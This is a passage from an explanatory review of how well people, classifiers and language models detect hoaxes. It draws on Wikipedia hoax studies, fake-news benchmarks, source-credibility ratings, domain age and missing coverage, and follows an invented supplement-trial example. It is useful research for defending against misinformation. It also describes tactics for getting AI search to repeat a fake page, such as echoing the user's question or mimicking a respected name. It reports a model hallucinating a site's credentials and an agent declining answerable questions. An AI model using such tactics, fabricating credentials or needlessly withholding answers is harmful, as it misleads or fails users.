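Many of the hoaxes were easy to catch. At least half of those that failed at patrol had no links to other Wikipedia articles, so they didn't look like Wikipedia articles. Appearance also seems to have misled the editors, since the genuine articles they wrongly flagged had, on average, less of Wikipedia's usual formatting than the hoaxes that succeeded.

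To test how well ordinary readers spot hoaxes, the researchers took 64 hoaxes that had lasted at least a month and drawn at least five views a day. They chose 64 genuine articles with similar length, formatting and links, and made 320 pairs of one hoax and one genuine article. Ten paid online workers judged each pair without searching the web or following links. The workers picked out the hoax 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

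The workers tended to suspect short articles, although the hoaxes were slightly longer on average. The third of hoaxes that were hardest to spot were about 2.7 times as long as the easiest third. Workers also mistook some genuine articles for hoaxes. In pairs that included an article about DXMM, a real radio station in the Philippines, they chose correctly only 31% of the time. That article was short, had no links and was clumsily written.

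On the same pairs, a classifier was right 86% of the time. This was a much simpler program than a language model, which the researchers had trained on labelled examples of hoaxes and genuine articles. It used four groups of features:

- appearance, meaning the article's length, its formatting and how many links it had for its length;
- the network around it, measured by how often the articles it linked to also linked to one another;
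- earlier mentions of its title in other Wikipedia articles, with their dates and who added them;
- its creator's record, meaning the age of the account and the number of previous edits.

With the appearance features alone, the classifier scored 47%, about the same as guessing, so its success depended on information from outside the article. Appearance may still be useful in general, because the researchers had matched these pairs on appearance and a score near chance was expected. The workers had no access to the outside information, so the experiment didn't test whether the classifier would beat a fact-checker who was free to search. The workers probably reached 66% by judging whether the content made sense, which the classifier couldn't do.

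The creator's record was among the most useful groups of signals. Accounts less than an hour old created only about 3% of genuine articles, compared with 25% of successful hoaxes, a likelihood ratio of about 8. But they also created 25% of the wrongly flagged articles. So once an editor suspects an article, a brand-new account may be little help in telling a successful hoax from an honest beginner's work.

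Earlier mentions were revealing partly because hoaxers seem to have faked them. Among successful hoaxes with an earlier mention, 24% were first mentioned less than an hour before the article appeared, compared with under 5% of genuine articles. Anonymous users added 45% of the first mentions for hoaxes and 19% for genuine articles. Kumar and colleagues suspect that many of the anonymous users were the hoaxers. A model that counts mentions of Ulvexa without checking when they appeared could be fooled in the same way.

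Network features were about as useful as the creator's record, but the number of links is less informative and easier to fake. Successful hoaxes had a median of 11 links to other Wikipedia articles, compared with 12 for genuine articles. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023) also found little difference in the number of links.

When the researchers ran the classifier over Wikipedia's whole history, it flagged an article about Steve Moertel, supposedly a popcorn entrepreneur born in Cairo. An editor confirmed that the article was a hoax and deleted it, nearly seven years after it appeared. A model judging a page on the open web would struggle to copy this method, because ordinary websites lack Wikipedia's public record of every edit and who made it. Archives and registration records replace only a small part of that record.

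### Time, silence and corrections

The biggest advantage fact-checkers and Wikipedia editors have over a chatbot may be time. A Wikipedia discussion can run for a week, and a reporter can wait for a hospital to call back. A search agent could spend longer on a suspicious page than chatbots usually do, but more searching won't help much if the evidence isn't online yet.

Professionals can also leave out claims they can't confirm, and few readers will notice if a newspaper doesn't mention the Ulvexa trial. This is harder for a chatbot, because a parent who has asked a direct question will notice if the chatbot avoids it. Testers may also penalise the chatbot for not answering, as NewsGuard does in its fail rate.

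When professionals make a mistake, they can correct it in public. A newspaper can add a correction to its article, and once Wikipedia's editors delete a hoax, nobody else will find it there. A chatbot's answer is private and stays in the conversation unchanged. If the developer fixes the problem the next day, the parent who has already read that Ulvexa is safe won't find out unless they ask again.

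## Signs in the writing

A model can check a page by reading its text closely, without searching further. Researchers have proposed signs of fabrication such as sensational wording, missing references and internal contradictions. Some of these signs concern the style of the writing, while others concern whether the content is plausible.

The invented page about the Ulvexa trial could show signs of a hoax in its style, such as a headline about "the miracle supplement every mother needs", or in its content, such as an implausible claim that the hospital tested 40,000 toddlers in a fortnight. The page might also contradict itself, with 120 children in the summary and 150 in the results. A model can see at once that a page has no references, but it has to know the literature to recognise an invented reference without searching.

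A deceiver can easily fix the style by asking a chatbot to rewrite the page as a news report. Making the content plausible takes more thought. Chatbots repeated claims about bixonimania even though the fake papers contained open admissions that they were made up, which should have been enough to identify the hoax. Most deceivers also have good reason to leave such admissions out.

Sensational wording is also common on honest pages. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) found at least one manipulative device in 63.9% of 63,926 Chinese news headlines. If that rate is typical of genuine news, such devices can be at most about 1.6 times as common in hoaxes, even if every hoax has one. More extreme wording may be rarer in honest headlines, which would make it a stronger sign of a hoax.

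*Truth over Tricks* (2025) tested whether detectors rely on sentiment, style, topic and perplexity (how hard the wording is for a language model to predict). It calls these cues shortcuts because a detector that relies on them can do well on one collection of articles and badly on another.

### Hoaxes in Wikipedia's house style

Hoaxers on Wikipedia usually copy its style. In one deletion discussion, an editor wrote of a hoax, "I wouldn't have questioned it had I come across it organically." *HOAXPEDIA* (Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke, 2024) collects 311 Wikipedia hoaxes and about 30,000 genuine articles with similar titles, so that a classifier can't succeed just by learning which subjects hoaxers prefer. Median sentence length was 22.0 words in the hoaxes and 21.2 in the genuine articles, and the median readability grades were 9.5 and 9.4. The hoaxes were shorter overall, with a median of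 1,057 words versus 1,777.

The researchers trained several small language models to pick out the hoaxes and scored them by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The judge in the invented example of 100 documents has a precision of 47% and a recall of 80%, which gives an F1 of 0.59.

| What the classifier used | 1 hoax to 2 genuine | 1 to 10 | 1 to 100 |
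|---|---|---|---|
| Full text (RoBERTa-large) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Full text (ALBERT-base, a much smaller model) | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| First sentence only (RoBERTa-large) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Edit history only | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

F1 tends to fall as hoaxes get rarer, even if the judge stays the same. Suppose a judge flags 80% of hoaxes and 10% of genuine articles. Given 100 hoaxes and 200 genuine articles, it correctly flags 80 hoaxes and wrongly flags 20 genuine articles, for an F1 of 0.80. Given the same 100 hoaxes and 10,000 genuine articles, it still catches 80 hoaxes but wrongly flags 1,000 genuine articles, and its F1 drops to 0.14.

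RoBERTa-large largely avoided this fall on the full text. The researchers trained it afresh for each ratio, so it could learn to flag more cautiously when hoaxes were rare. They reported its precision and recall for a version of the test that left out each article's first sentence. Recall was 80% with one hoax for every two real articles and 51% with one for every 100. The precision figures and test set sizes imply that the model was about 10 times as likely to flag a hoax as a real article at the first ratio, and about 180 times as likely at the second.

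Those ratios are very high, but they may not carry over to the open web, because the classifier was trained on more than 200 known hoaxes from the same site. The researchers also recovered deleted hoaxes from the Internet Archive, so the classifier may have detected traces of archiving as well as signs of fabrication.

Prompted models did much worse. Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke asked four small open models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, whether articles were hoaxes. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hoaxes and genuine articles. The best model, Llama 2 13B, scored 0.58 on full articles, and 0.59 when the prompt included examples. After further training, all four scored about 0.5 when there was one hoax for every 100 genuine articles, because they labeled every article genuine.

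The edit-history classifier used only the months in which people had edited each article, and it did slightly better than the best text classifier. But its score probably overstates how well it would catch a live hoax. Hoaxes often had a burst of edits near the end of their histories. The researchers attribute this to deletion discussions, which means editors already suspected the articles by then. The classifier also saw the actual calendar months, so it could have identified deleted hoaxes by their lack of recent edits. The researchers could recover histories for only 164 of the 311 hoaxes.

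### Judging news by its text alone

Larger models can recognise most fake news from the text, but some also flag a lot of real news. The Brazilian study *Too Good to Be True?* (Gambarra, Jerônimo and Campelo, 2025) tested four models on 184 English news texts. Half were true stories from outlets such as Reuters and the BBC, and half were fakes found through fact-checking sites. The models were prompted to ignore anything they knew about the events and judge only the text's coherence, arguments, language, references and structure.

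All four models flagged at least 94.6% of the fakes. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also flagged 42.4% of the true stories, and GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 flagged more than 60%. Only Llama 3.1 70B flagged fewer than 10%. In a second experiment, the researchers added definitions and examples of different types of falsehood to the prompt. The share of true stories flagged rose by about 28 percentage points for Llama and Claude and fell by 12 for GPT-4o.

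The models were also poor at identifying which parts of a fake were false. The best models marked roughly the right passages in only 38% of the fakes that mixed truth and falsehood. In the rest, a warning based on the marked passages would have poorly explained the problem to the user.

Newer models catch far more fakes when the prompt doesn't list signs to look for. In *Many Ways to Be Fake* (2026), Wang, Koneru and colleagues used AI to write 6,798 fake news articles, removed any statement that an article was fictional, and asked various models to classify the articles. The table shows the share of fakes that three of the models caught among articles that an AI had revised in one to three rounds.

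| How the researchers made the fake | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI only a topic | 10% | 67% | 92% |
| Built a story around a false claim | 29% | 88% | 95% |
| Slightly altered a true claim | 2% | 52% | 66% |
| Imitated a real news article | 12% | 64% | 75% |

Even Gemini missed a third of the slightly altered stories, which resemble the hoax facts Kumar and colleagues described. Adding fabricated authorities or extra context made fakes easier to catch, while adding true facts or adjusting the style made them harder to catch. When Gemini was right, its reasoning summaries mostly cited factual inconsistencies and wrong names. This suggests it relied more on content than on style, although such summaries may leave out what influenced the model.

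One of the fakes reported that the Three Stooges had performed at the first Super Bowl halftime show in 1967. A model can reject that story if it knows who performed, but this kind of knowledge doesn't help with a product somebody invented last month.

This test contained only fakes, so a model that called everything fake would have scored 100%. The share of fakes a model catches can therefore be misleading on its own. GPT-4o caught at least 94.6% of the fakes in the Brazilian study but only 10% of Wang's topic-only articles. The studies used different fakes, and the Brazilian prompt also told GPT-4o what to be suspicious of. In that study, it flagged most of the true stories too.

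*JailNewsBench* (2026) tested whether models could tell factual articles from fakes that the models had written themselves. GPT-5 did best, with an F1 score of 68.2 out of 100, where guessing would score 50. Having written a fake evidently did little to help a model recognise it.

*Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) tests how often models wrongly flag real news. The models saw only the text of real articles from GossipCop, a collection of mostly celebrity news. GPT-5.2 flagged 20.9% of the entertainment stories and 12.1% of the hard news, and DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 17.5% and 7.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash flagged between 0.8% and 1.5% of each type.

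These false-alarm rates are much lower than most of the Brazilian ones. But Lai measured hits only for DeepSeek, which caught 51.3% of 347 fake entertainment stories. Claude and Gemini may have avoided false alarms by missing most fakes. A likelihood ratio combining Gemini's low false-alarm rate with its high hit rate in Wang's test would mean little, because the two tests used different articles and prompts.

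The models may also have memorized some of the celebrity stories, since researchers published the collection in 2020. Models flagged nearly half of the genuine passages when Zhang and Stadie asked them about news from after their knowledge cutoff.

To test how much style mattered, Lai had DeepSeek rewrite 50 real entertainment stories as hard news. DeepSeek flagged five of the originals and five of the rewrites. GPT-5.2's flags rose from 11 to 16, and the other two models each flagged one more. If gossipy wording had caused most of the false alarms, the rewrites should have reduced them. But the rewrites were about 40% shorter, and some lost names or other details, so Lai treats the result only as evidence against a purely stylistic explanation.

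### Fluent text from a machine

Clumsy writing was never a reliable sign of a hoax, and hoaxers can now fix it in seconds. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people, who couldn't reliably distinguish machine-written news from human-written news, even when the text came from fairly small models.

People did somewhat better when asked whether a story was true. According to *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), they correctly judged 75.1% of machine-written fakes and 65.8% of machine-written true items, so they wrongly suspected about a third of the true ones.

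Even a detector that recognised machine-written text perfectly could not reliably identify hoaxes this way, because honest writers also use chatbots to draft and polish their work. In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) showed what can happen when a detector confuses machine-written text with false text. They trained classifiers on true news written by people and fake news written by both people and ChatGPT, so every machine-written article in the training data was fake.

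On celebrity news, one classifier, RoBERTa-large, flagged 99.9% of the machine-written fakes and 78% of the human-written ones. It also wrongly flagged 19% of the human-written true articles and 76% of the true articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased. A fake was therefore about 4 times as likely to be flagged as a true article when the text was human-written, but only 1.3 times as likely when it was machine-written.

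Su and colleagues largely fixed the problem by adding machine-paraphrased true news to the training data. RoBERTa-large then mislabeled only about 9% of such articles as fake and caught more of the human-written fakes.

These were trained classifiers, and a chatbot that receives only a prompt may not make the same mistake. The rewritten stories in Lai's experiment were also machine-written, so they offer a little evidence on this. DeepSeek flagged no more of them than of the originals. GPT-5.2 flagged five more, but that could equally be due to detail lost in the rewriting or to the machine-written wording.

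### Which text wins when pages disagree

A model may detect that a page has no references and still base its answer on it. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) tested which features of a text influence a model's answer. They took contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and found real web pages that supported each side. They then gave a model one passage for "yes" and one for "no", told it to use only those passages, and recorded its answer. A passage's win rate is how often the model's answer matched it across pairings with different opposing passages.

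Next, they edited the passages and measured how the win rates changed. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with this, adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had little effect or lowered the win rate. Making a passage more obviously relevant to the question raised the win rate substantially, even when the only edit was an opening line saying the text was about the user's question.

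The models included GPT-4, Claude Instant and Llama 2. Wan and colleagues also asked models to rate from 1 to 5 how convincing each passage was, and the ratings were only weakly related to which passages the models' answers agreed with.

Nobody had fabricated these pages for the test, so it didn't measure hoax detection. But it suggests an easy tactic for a deceiver, who could title a page "Is Ulvexa safe for children?" and then answer that question directly. Honest FAQ pages do the same, so a model can't treat a close match to the user's question as a sign of a hoax.

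Style does affect newer models in some circumstances. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) tested 16 models while varying how a text expressed its claims. The models followed the text more often when it used formal language, appeals to authority or emotional appeals, and less often when it used weak or questioning language. The task differed from choosing between two web pages, so this doesn't directly contradict the earlier result. A formal tone and a quoted expert are also easy to fake.

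### What a sign in the text is worth

The error rates from these tests give rough likelihood ratios for a verdict based on the whole text.

| Judge and material | Fakes flagged | Genuine items flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, Brazilian test | about 95% | about 9% | about 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Brazilian test | 97% | 42% | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o, Brazilian test | at most 100% | over 60% | under 1.7 |
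| DeepSeek-V3.2, entertainment news | 51% | 17.5% | 2.9 |
| People, machine-written items | 75% | 34% | 2.2 |

Llama's ratio is an outlier, and it fell below 3 when the prompt changed in the second Brazilian experiment. A ratio of 2 or 3 is a fairer estimate for a prompted model's verdict on the text. If 10% of pages are hoaxes, a flag with that ratio raises the probability to between 18% and 25%, which might justify another search but not a warning that the page is probably a hoax.

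These verdicts draw on content as well as style, so a single stylistic sign is probably worth less. For sentence length or readability on Wikipedia, the ratio must be close to 1. The text is more useful when a hoaxer has been careless or has contradicted something in the model's training data, as in the Three Stooges story. It is least useful when the subject is new and obscure and the page reads like a sober news report. The Ulvexa page could easily be such a case.

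The absence of a flag is also weak evidence that a page is real. DeepSeek failed to flag 48.7% of the fake entertainment stories and correctly passed 82.5% of the real ones, so a fake story was about 0.6 times as likely as a real one to go unflagged. If the parent's page had a 10% chance of being a hoax beforehand, it would still have a 6% chance after DeepSeek failed to flag it.

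## Signs about the site: domain age, reputation and the look of authority

A deceiver needs only seconds to make a page read like serious news, but needs longer to establish a website's history. A site's domain, the main part of its address (such as reuters.com), has a registration date, and a site that lasts may also build up a reputation. A model could use the domain's age or the site's reputation to judge a page whose text shows no sign of a hoax.

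### How old is the address?

Anyone who wants a website with its own domain name has to register that name. This creates a record that is usually public and normally includes the registration date. A program can retrieve the record by sending the domain name to a server that uses the Registration Data Access Protocol (RDAP), which has largely replaced an older system called WHOIS.

Security software often treats a recently registered domain as a sign of phishing, in which a criminal imitates a page such as a bank's login page to steal passwords. The bank has probably had its domain for decades, whereas the phishing domain is usually new, because browsers and email providers block a phishing site once people report it, and the criminal then has to register another domain.

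In *CRED-1*, by contrast, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) concluded that domain age "is not a strong misinformation signal". They merged two public lists of problem sites into a set of 2,672 domains and found registration dates for 2,325 (87%). Those domains were between 0.9 and 31.6 years old, with a median of 14.0 years. In their own credibility score, which runs from 0 to 1, age normally accounts for at most 0.05.

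The median alone can't support that conclusion. Calculating a likelihood ratio also requires the ages of reputable sites, and the researchers' list includes only eight domains they class as reliable.

The list also under-represents new sites. One of its two sources, OpenSources, dates from 2016 and supplied 825 domains. These should be at least about ten years old, unless a domain lapsed and somebody registered it again. The youngest domain with a known age was about 11 months old, much older than the three-week-old domain of the invented Ulvexa site. Some short-lived hoax sites may be among the 347 domains without a date, and others probably vanished before anyone could list them.

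Most of the listed sites also differ from a one-off hoax. Half are "mixed" outlets that publish some factual reporting alongside misleading material, and only 493 are in the "fake" category. A conspiracy site with regular readers has good reason to keep its address for 15 years, while someone who wants chatbots to recommend a made-up supplement may need one for only a few weeks.

A very young domain could be a strong sign of a hoax even if most hoaxes are on old domains. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of hoax pages and 2% of genuine pages are on domains less than three months old. The median hoax could still be on a 14-year-old domain, but a young domain would have a likelihood ratio of 10. If 10% of all pages were hoaxes, a young domain would raise the probability of a hoax to 53%. An older domain would have a ratio of about 0.8 (80% divided by 98%) and would lower the probability only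 to 8%.

The real ratio would depend on the question. If the question is about a product that went on sale last month, genuine pages are often on new domains too, which would bring the ratio closer to 1. Kumar and colleagues found something similar on Wikipedia, where brand-new accounts had created as large a share of the wrongly flagged articles as of the successful hoaxes.

Domain age is also little help when a hoax is on an established site. Germain put his on his personal website, and Makosiewicz put one of his false stories on Medium and another on Reddit. Looking up a Medium post's domain gives the age of Medium's domain, however new the post is. The same is true of a fake paper on a preprint server, where scientists post papers before peer review. A hoaxer can also buy an old domain.

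A domain's registration date may be most useful when it contradicts the page, as with the Ulvexa institute's claim to have been founded in 1998. An honest institute might have moved to a new domain, but then a search should find older pages that mention the institute.

Ordinary security warnings are unlikely to catch such a site. Google Safe Browsing, which warns people about malware and phishing, flagged only two of the 2,672 domains in CRED-1.

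### Outlets that models already know

A model's training data may include a great deal about an established news outlet. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023, updated 2025) tested what nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta had learned about 7,523 news sites. The models were given only each site's domain name and had to rate its credibility from 0 to 1, or answer −1 if the site was unfamiliar.

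The researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings using rank correlation, which is 1 when two raters put the sites in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.50 between models and experts, and 0.79 between pairs of models. The models therefore probably share many of their mistakes, so asking a second model is a weak check on the first.

Each company's larger models were more likely to decline to rate a site, especially an obscure one, while its smaller models made more errors. The researchers checked the responses for 200 sites by hand and found that five of the nine models had confused aldf.com, the site of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, with that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. A deceiver might exploit such confusion by giving a fake organisation the same initials as a respected one.

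In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) had six models read the homepage text of 2,286 news outlets and classify each outlet as reliable or unreliable, then compared the results with NewsGuard's ratings. The models caught between 85% and 97% of the unreliable outlets. But Llama 4 Maverick also rejected 35% of the reliable ones, and GPT-4o mini rejected 32%, so the likelihood ratio of an "unreliable" verdict from either model was at most about 3. The models were more likely to reject reliable outlets on the political right than those in the centre or on the left.

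Access to the homepage made little difference. Gemini's F1 score was 0.86 with the homepage and 0.78 with only the address, while GPT's scores were 0.79 and 0.77. This suggests that the models relied largely on information about the outlets from their training.

Text from a site can make a model worse at judging the site's authority. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) asked five fairly small open models to rank websites by authority and compared the results with PageRank, which scores a site by the number and importance of the sites that link to it. The best model reached a correlation of 0.75 from domain names alone. Adding text from the sites usually lowered the correlation, in one model's case from 0.66 to 0.27. However, PageRank measures prominence, so an honest village newspaper might score no better than a hoax site.

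Loru and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash assessed 27 Italian outlets. The agents chose and ranked five criteria from a list of six, then read each outlet's homepage and up to two articles. They identified all the unreliable outlets but wrongly rated many reliable ones unreliable. Fifty volunteers followed the same procedure, and their verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's.

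The agents consistently put "ownership transparency" among their top three criteria, while the volunteers often put it last. The agents could judge ownership only from the site's own pages, which limits any resemblance to the fact-checkers' habit of asking who is behind a site.

### Sites that models have never met

A new hoax site has no reputation for a model to recall. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), a study of how models choose between conflicting sources, distinguishes "reputed credibility", which is based on what third parties report about a source, from "presumed credibility", which is based on general assumptions. A model that doesn't search can judge an unknown site only by such assumptions, and a deceiver can exploit them by choosing a name such as "Child Nutrition Institute".

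Some models guess a site's credibility when they should report that they have no information about it. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) gives the example of gooddaytemple.com, which the ratings organisation Media Bias/Fact Check rates low in credibility. Llama 3.3 also rated it low, because it could find no information about the site. The rating was correct, but the same reasoning would give a low rating to any honest site that opened last month. Google's Gemma 3 rated the site medium and described it as a California charity with annual reports and a four-star rating from a charity evaluator. The researchers judged this description a hallucination.

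They built a system that avoids this problem by rating a site from its articles, without seeing the domain name:

1. For each article, Llama 3.3 judges whether the title is honest and whether the text is biased or uses propaganda techniques. It also compares the article's claims with the results of a Google search.
2. The system gives newer articles more weight. An article's weight is 1 / (*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of years between its publication and that of the site's newest article. An article from two years earlier therefore counts for a third as much as the newest one.
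3. A decision tree, which applies a series of simple tests to the weighted results, rates the site as low, medium or high in credibility.

The researchers tested the system on 60 domains with articles published after Llama 3.3's release. It rated 92% of them correctly and missed the other five by one step, such as medium instead of low. GPT-5.5, rating the same domains from its own knowledge, was right 56% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Only half of the domains were new, and the rest were established sites with new articles.

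The system would probably do worse on a site built for a single hoax, since such a site may have only one or two pages. In an earlier test on a wider range of sites, it made no errors on domains with at least eight articles, but it rated two low-credibility sites as highly credible after seeing only one article from each.

Much of the system's success also came from its Google search. The most important feature in the decision tree was the weighted share of articles whose claims matched the search results, while the score for page design had no effect. The system therefore relied heavily on other sites' coverage, and a search for Ulvexa would find almost none.

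### The look of authority

A familiar source can influence which information a model passes on, even when the content is the same. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of news stories or research papers with the same meaning but different source labels, and asked which was better. Several models, especially the larger ones, consistently preferred certain sources.

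In another test, the models chose between real articles on 3,855 events, published by left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Swapping the outlets' names between articles noticeably changed the models' choices. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little to reduce this bias and sometimes made it worse.

Khan and colleagues warn that impersonators could exploit these preferences. The models often recognised an outlet by its web address or social media handle if this looked similar to its name, but could fail to recognise it otherwise. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it saw the full name, but in 53% when it saw the handle @apfactcheck. If models rely on appearance in this way, a fake site could benefit from an address that resembles a respected name.

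The models also responded inconsistently to the age of a source. They often treated "K years old" as a different level of prestige from "established in year Y", although both phrases give the same information. The effect of adding domain age to search results might therefore depend on the wording.

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that models strongly preferred some sources over others in live searches for products, hotels and research papers. The study compared pairs of results in which the worse result met every requirement the better one met except one. When the worse result came from a source the model preferred and the better one from a source it tended to avoid, the model picked the worse result 68% of the time. With the sources reversed, it did so only 2% of the time. Both figures are medians across models and types of search, and count only cases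 in which the model picked exactly one of the two results.

Such preferences could protect users when a hoax on a little-known site competes with a page from a trusted one. But they could also favor a hoax on a popular platform, and they offer little protection when the hoax is the only result. Song and colleagues found that supplying missing information weakened the preference, which suggests that models rely more on the source when information is missing. A prompt that countered the models' preconceptions about sources also weakened the preference, unlike the instruction that Khan and colleagues tried.

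These experiments used either the same content under different labels or genuine content. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) varied how trustworthy a source looked separately from whether it was correct. It replaced the search tools of 12 systems with a simulator that wrote a new document for each query. To make a document look untrustworthy, the simulator gave it an address from the OpenSources list and wrote it as clickbait. One accurate account of the composer Debussy began, "OMG you won't believe how Debussy totally changed the game". A false but respectable-looking one calmly described him as a Baroque composer from the 17th century.

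When every document was accurate but looked untrustworthy, some systems hardly reacted. Search-R1, a small open search agent, answered between 78% and 80% of questions correctly however trustworthy the documents looked. GPT-5-mini was more cautious. At its low reasoning setting, it declined to answer 22.5% of the questions, up from 14.0% when the documents looked trustworthy. At the high setting, it used all 100 of its allowed searches in 62.7% of runs, up from 32.0%. This caution was reasonable, but it left users without answers that the documents could have supplied.

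The false documents that looked trustworthy are closer to a well-made hoax. When the search returned only these, the open system DR-Tulu gave a wrong answer in 59.1% of runs, compared with 33.8% when the documents were accurate but irrelevant. Rousseau and colleagues suggest that an irrelevant document is easier to reject than a false one that addresses the question.

Some systems could answer questions from memory despite the false documents. GPT-5-mini, at its medium setting, correctly answered 60% of the questions in HotpotQA, an older set based on Wikipedia. On a harder set that models can rarely answer without searching, all the systems scored close to zero. Questions about Ulvexa would be more like those in the harder set.

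The simulator changed the address and the writing style together, so the experiment can't show which one made GPT-5-mini more cautious. The researchers also describe some of the junk documents as almost caricatures. Someone trying to deceive would normally avoid such obvious signs, so these results may overstate how cautious the systems would be with a real hoax.

### What assistants cite, and whether they check domain age

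Chat assistants mostly cite sources with good ratings, at least on subjects that fact-checkers have already covered. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) asked four assistants about 100 claims from fact-checking articles. The user wanted to check the claim in half of the chats and already believed it in the other half. They rated the cited sites mainly with data from Media Bias/Fact Check.

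| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Perplexity | Qwen Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible sources, as a share of rated citations | 75.2% | 71.4% | 86.3% | 80.0% |
| Low-credibility sources, as a share of rated citations | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Chats that cited a disinformation site | 14% | 15% | 3.5% | 4% |
| Average number of sources per chat | 14 | 20 | 6 | 8 |

Low-credibility sources made up a small share of GPT-5's citations, but it cited so many sources that 15% of its chats included a disinformation site. Low-credibility sources were 0.4% of its rated citations in thinking mode, compared with 2.2% without it. Across the four assistants, the researchers counted about 130 citations of disinformation sources on the war in Ukraine, roughly three quarters of them to outlets tied to Russian propaganda, such as News Pravda. A developer could block many of these with a list of known sites, but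 the list would miss new hoax sites.

The audit would also tend to miss new hoax sites. Vykopal and colleagues left unrated sites out of the first two rows of the table, and a site set up last month would probably have no rating. So an assistant could cite the Ulvexa page without changing either figure.

None of these studies gives evidence that current assistants check domain age. In Song and colleagues' live searches, the agents received only the title, content and address of each result. Rousseau and colleagues gave their agents only a search tool, not one for looking up a domain's registration date. When the sources looked untrustworthy, the GPT agents more often searched for a particular site and slightly more often used words such as "official".

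Loru and colleagues did not include age among the six criteria they offered their agents either. *SourceBench* (2026), which tests the quality of sources behind AI answers, considers dates but favours new pages. Its scoring guide gives full marks for freshness to a source updated within the past year, so a three-week-old hoax could receive them. The "page age" in Anthropic's search results is also the date of the last update.

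An assistant that can run code and connect to the internet could look up a domain's registration date through RDAP, and some may already do so occasionally. Developers could also add the date to every search result. They would need to compare the domain ages of new hoaxes with those of genuine pages on similar subjects to learn how much weight a model should give the date.

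## Whether anyone else reports it

A three-week-old site with no reputation could belong to a deceiver or to an honest newcomer, so a model can look for independent coverage, meaning reports of the same matter that don't derive from one another or from one author. For the Ulvexa trial, it would find only the institute's page and the two parenting blogs that link to it. How much that should worry the parent depends on what a search would find if the trial were real.

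### When silence is evidence

Silence counts against a page only if other people would probably have covered a true event of that kind, and the search would probably have found their coverage. Suppose others cover a share *c* of true events, and the search finds the coverage for a share *f* of those. The search then comes back empty for 1 − *c* × *f* of the true events. If it comes back empty for a share *s* of the hoaxes, then:

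likelihood ratio of silence = *s* / (1 − *c* × *f*)

The value of *s* is below 1 because some deceivers also plant supporting pages.

One invented page announces the winner of a hot-dog-eating world championship, and another reports that a village council has voted to move a bus stop. For both, the assumed value of *s* is 95% and the assumed hoax rate among such pages is 10%.

| | World championship | Village council decision |
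|---|---|---|
| True events that others cover (*c*) | 95% | 20% |
| Covered events for which the search finds the coverage (*f*) | 95% | 50% |
| Chance of silence if the event is real | 9.75% | 90% |
| Likelihood ratio of silence | 9.7 | 1.06 |
| Probability of a hoax after silence | 52% | 10.5% |

Silence makes it about an even bet that the championship is a hoax, but it is almost no evidence against the council's decision.

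A poor search weakens the evidence a lot. If the search would find coverage for only half of the championships that received any, the ratio drops to 1.8 and the probability of a hoax to 17%. A model can check its search by looking for something similar that certainly exists. Finding no coverage of this year's championship is stronger evidence of a hoax if the search finds last year's, but finding no coverage of a decision by that village council is very weak evidence if the search can't find any of the council's decisions.

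The choice of which claim to search for also matters. A small new supplement might be genuine and still have nothing online except its maker's website. A hospital trial on children, like the championship, would normally leave a public record.

Finding coverage is evidence against a hoax. With the numbers above, apparently independent coverage would cut the probability of a hoax from 10% to 0.6% for the championship, but only to 5% for the council. Genuine coverage of village councils is so rare in this example that planted coverage makes up a larger share of what the search finds.

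### Breaking news

True news often starts with a single report too. Suppose a minister resigns, and a search would find other coverage 20% of the time after 15 minutes and 90% after a day. If *s* is still 95%, finding no other coverage is almost worthless as evidence of a hoax after 15 minutes (a likelihood ratio of 1.2) but strong evidence after a day (a ratio of 9.5).

A model therefore needs to know when the story first appeared, which is hard if its search tool gives only the date of a page's last update. Search engines take time to index new pages, so *f* is also low in the first hours.

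Independent confirmation of an exclusive can take much longer. Other outlets may repeat a newspaper's investigation for days without confirming any of it themselves, so their reports add no independent evidence.

A model that has found one recent report can tell the user when it was published and that only one outlet has the story so far. That statement is correct whether the story is true or false. Calling the story a likely hoax is riskier, especially since the models in Zhang and Stadie's forecasting study often flagged genuine recent news.

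### One false article in an invented internet

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, tested whether search agents notice when no other source supports a claim. They generated four artificial internets with a total of 15,476 articles on 77 websites. The people, laws and companies in them are invented, so a model can't answer from memory. They also dropped any question that GPT-5 could answer without searching in at least two of four attempts, which left 587 questions.

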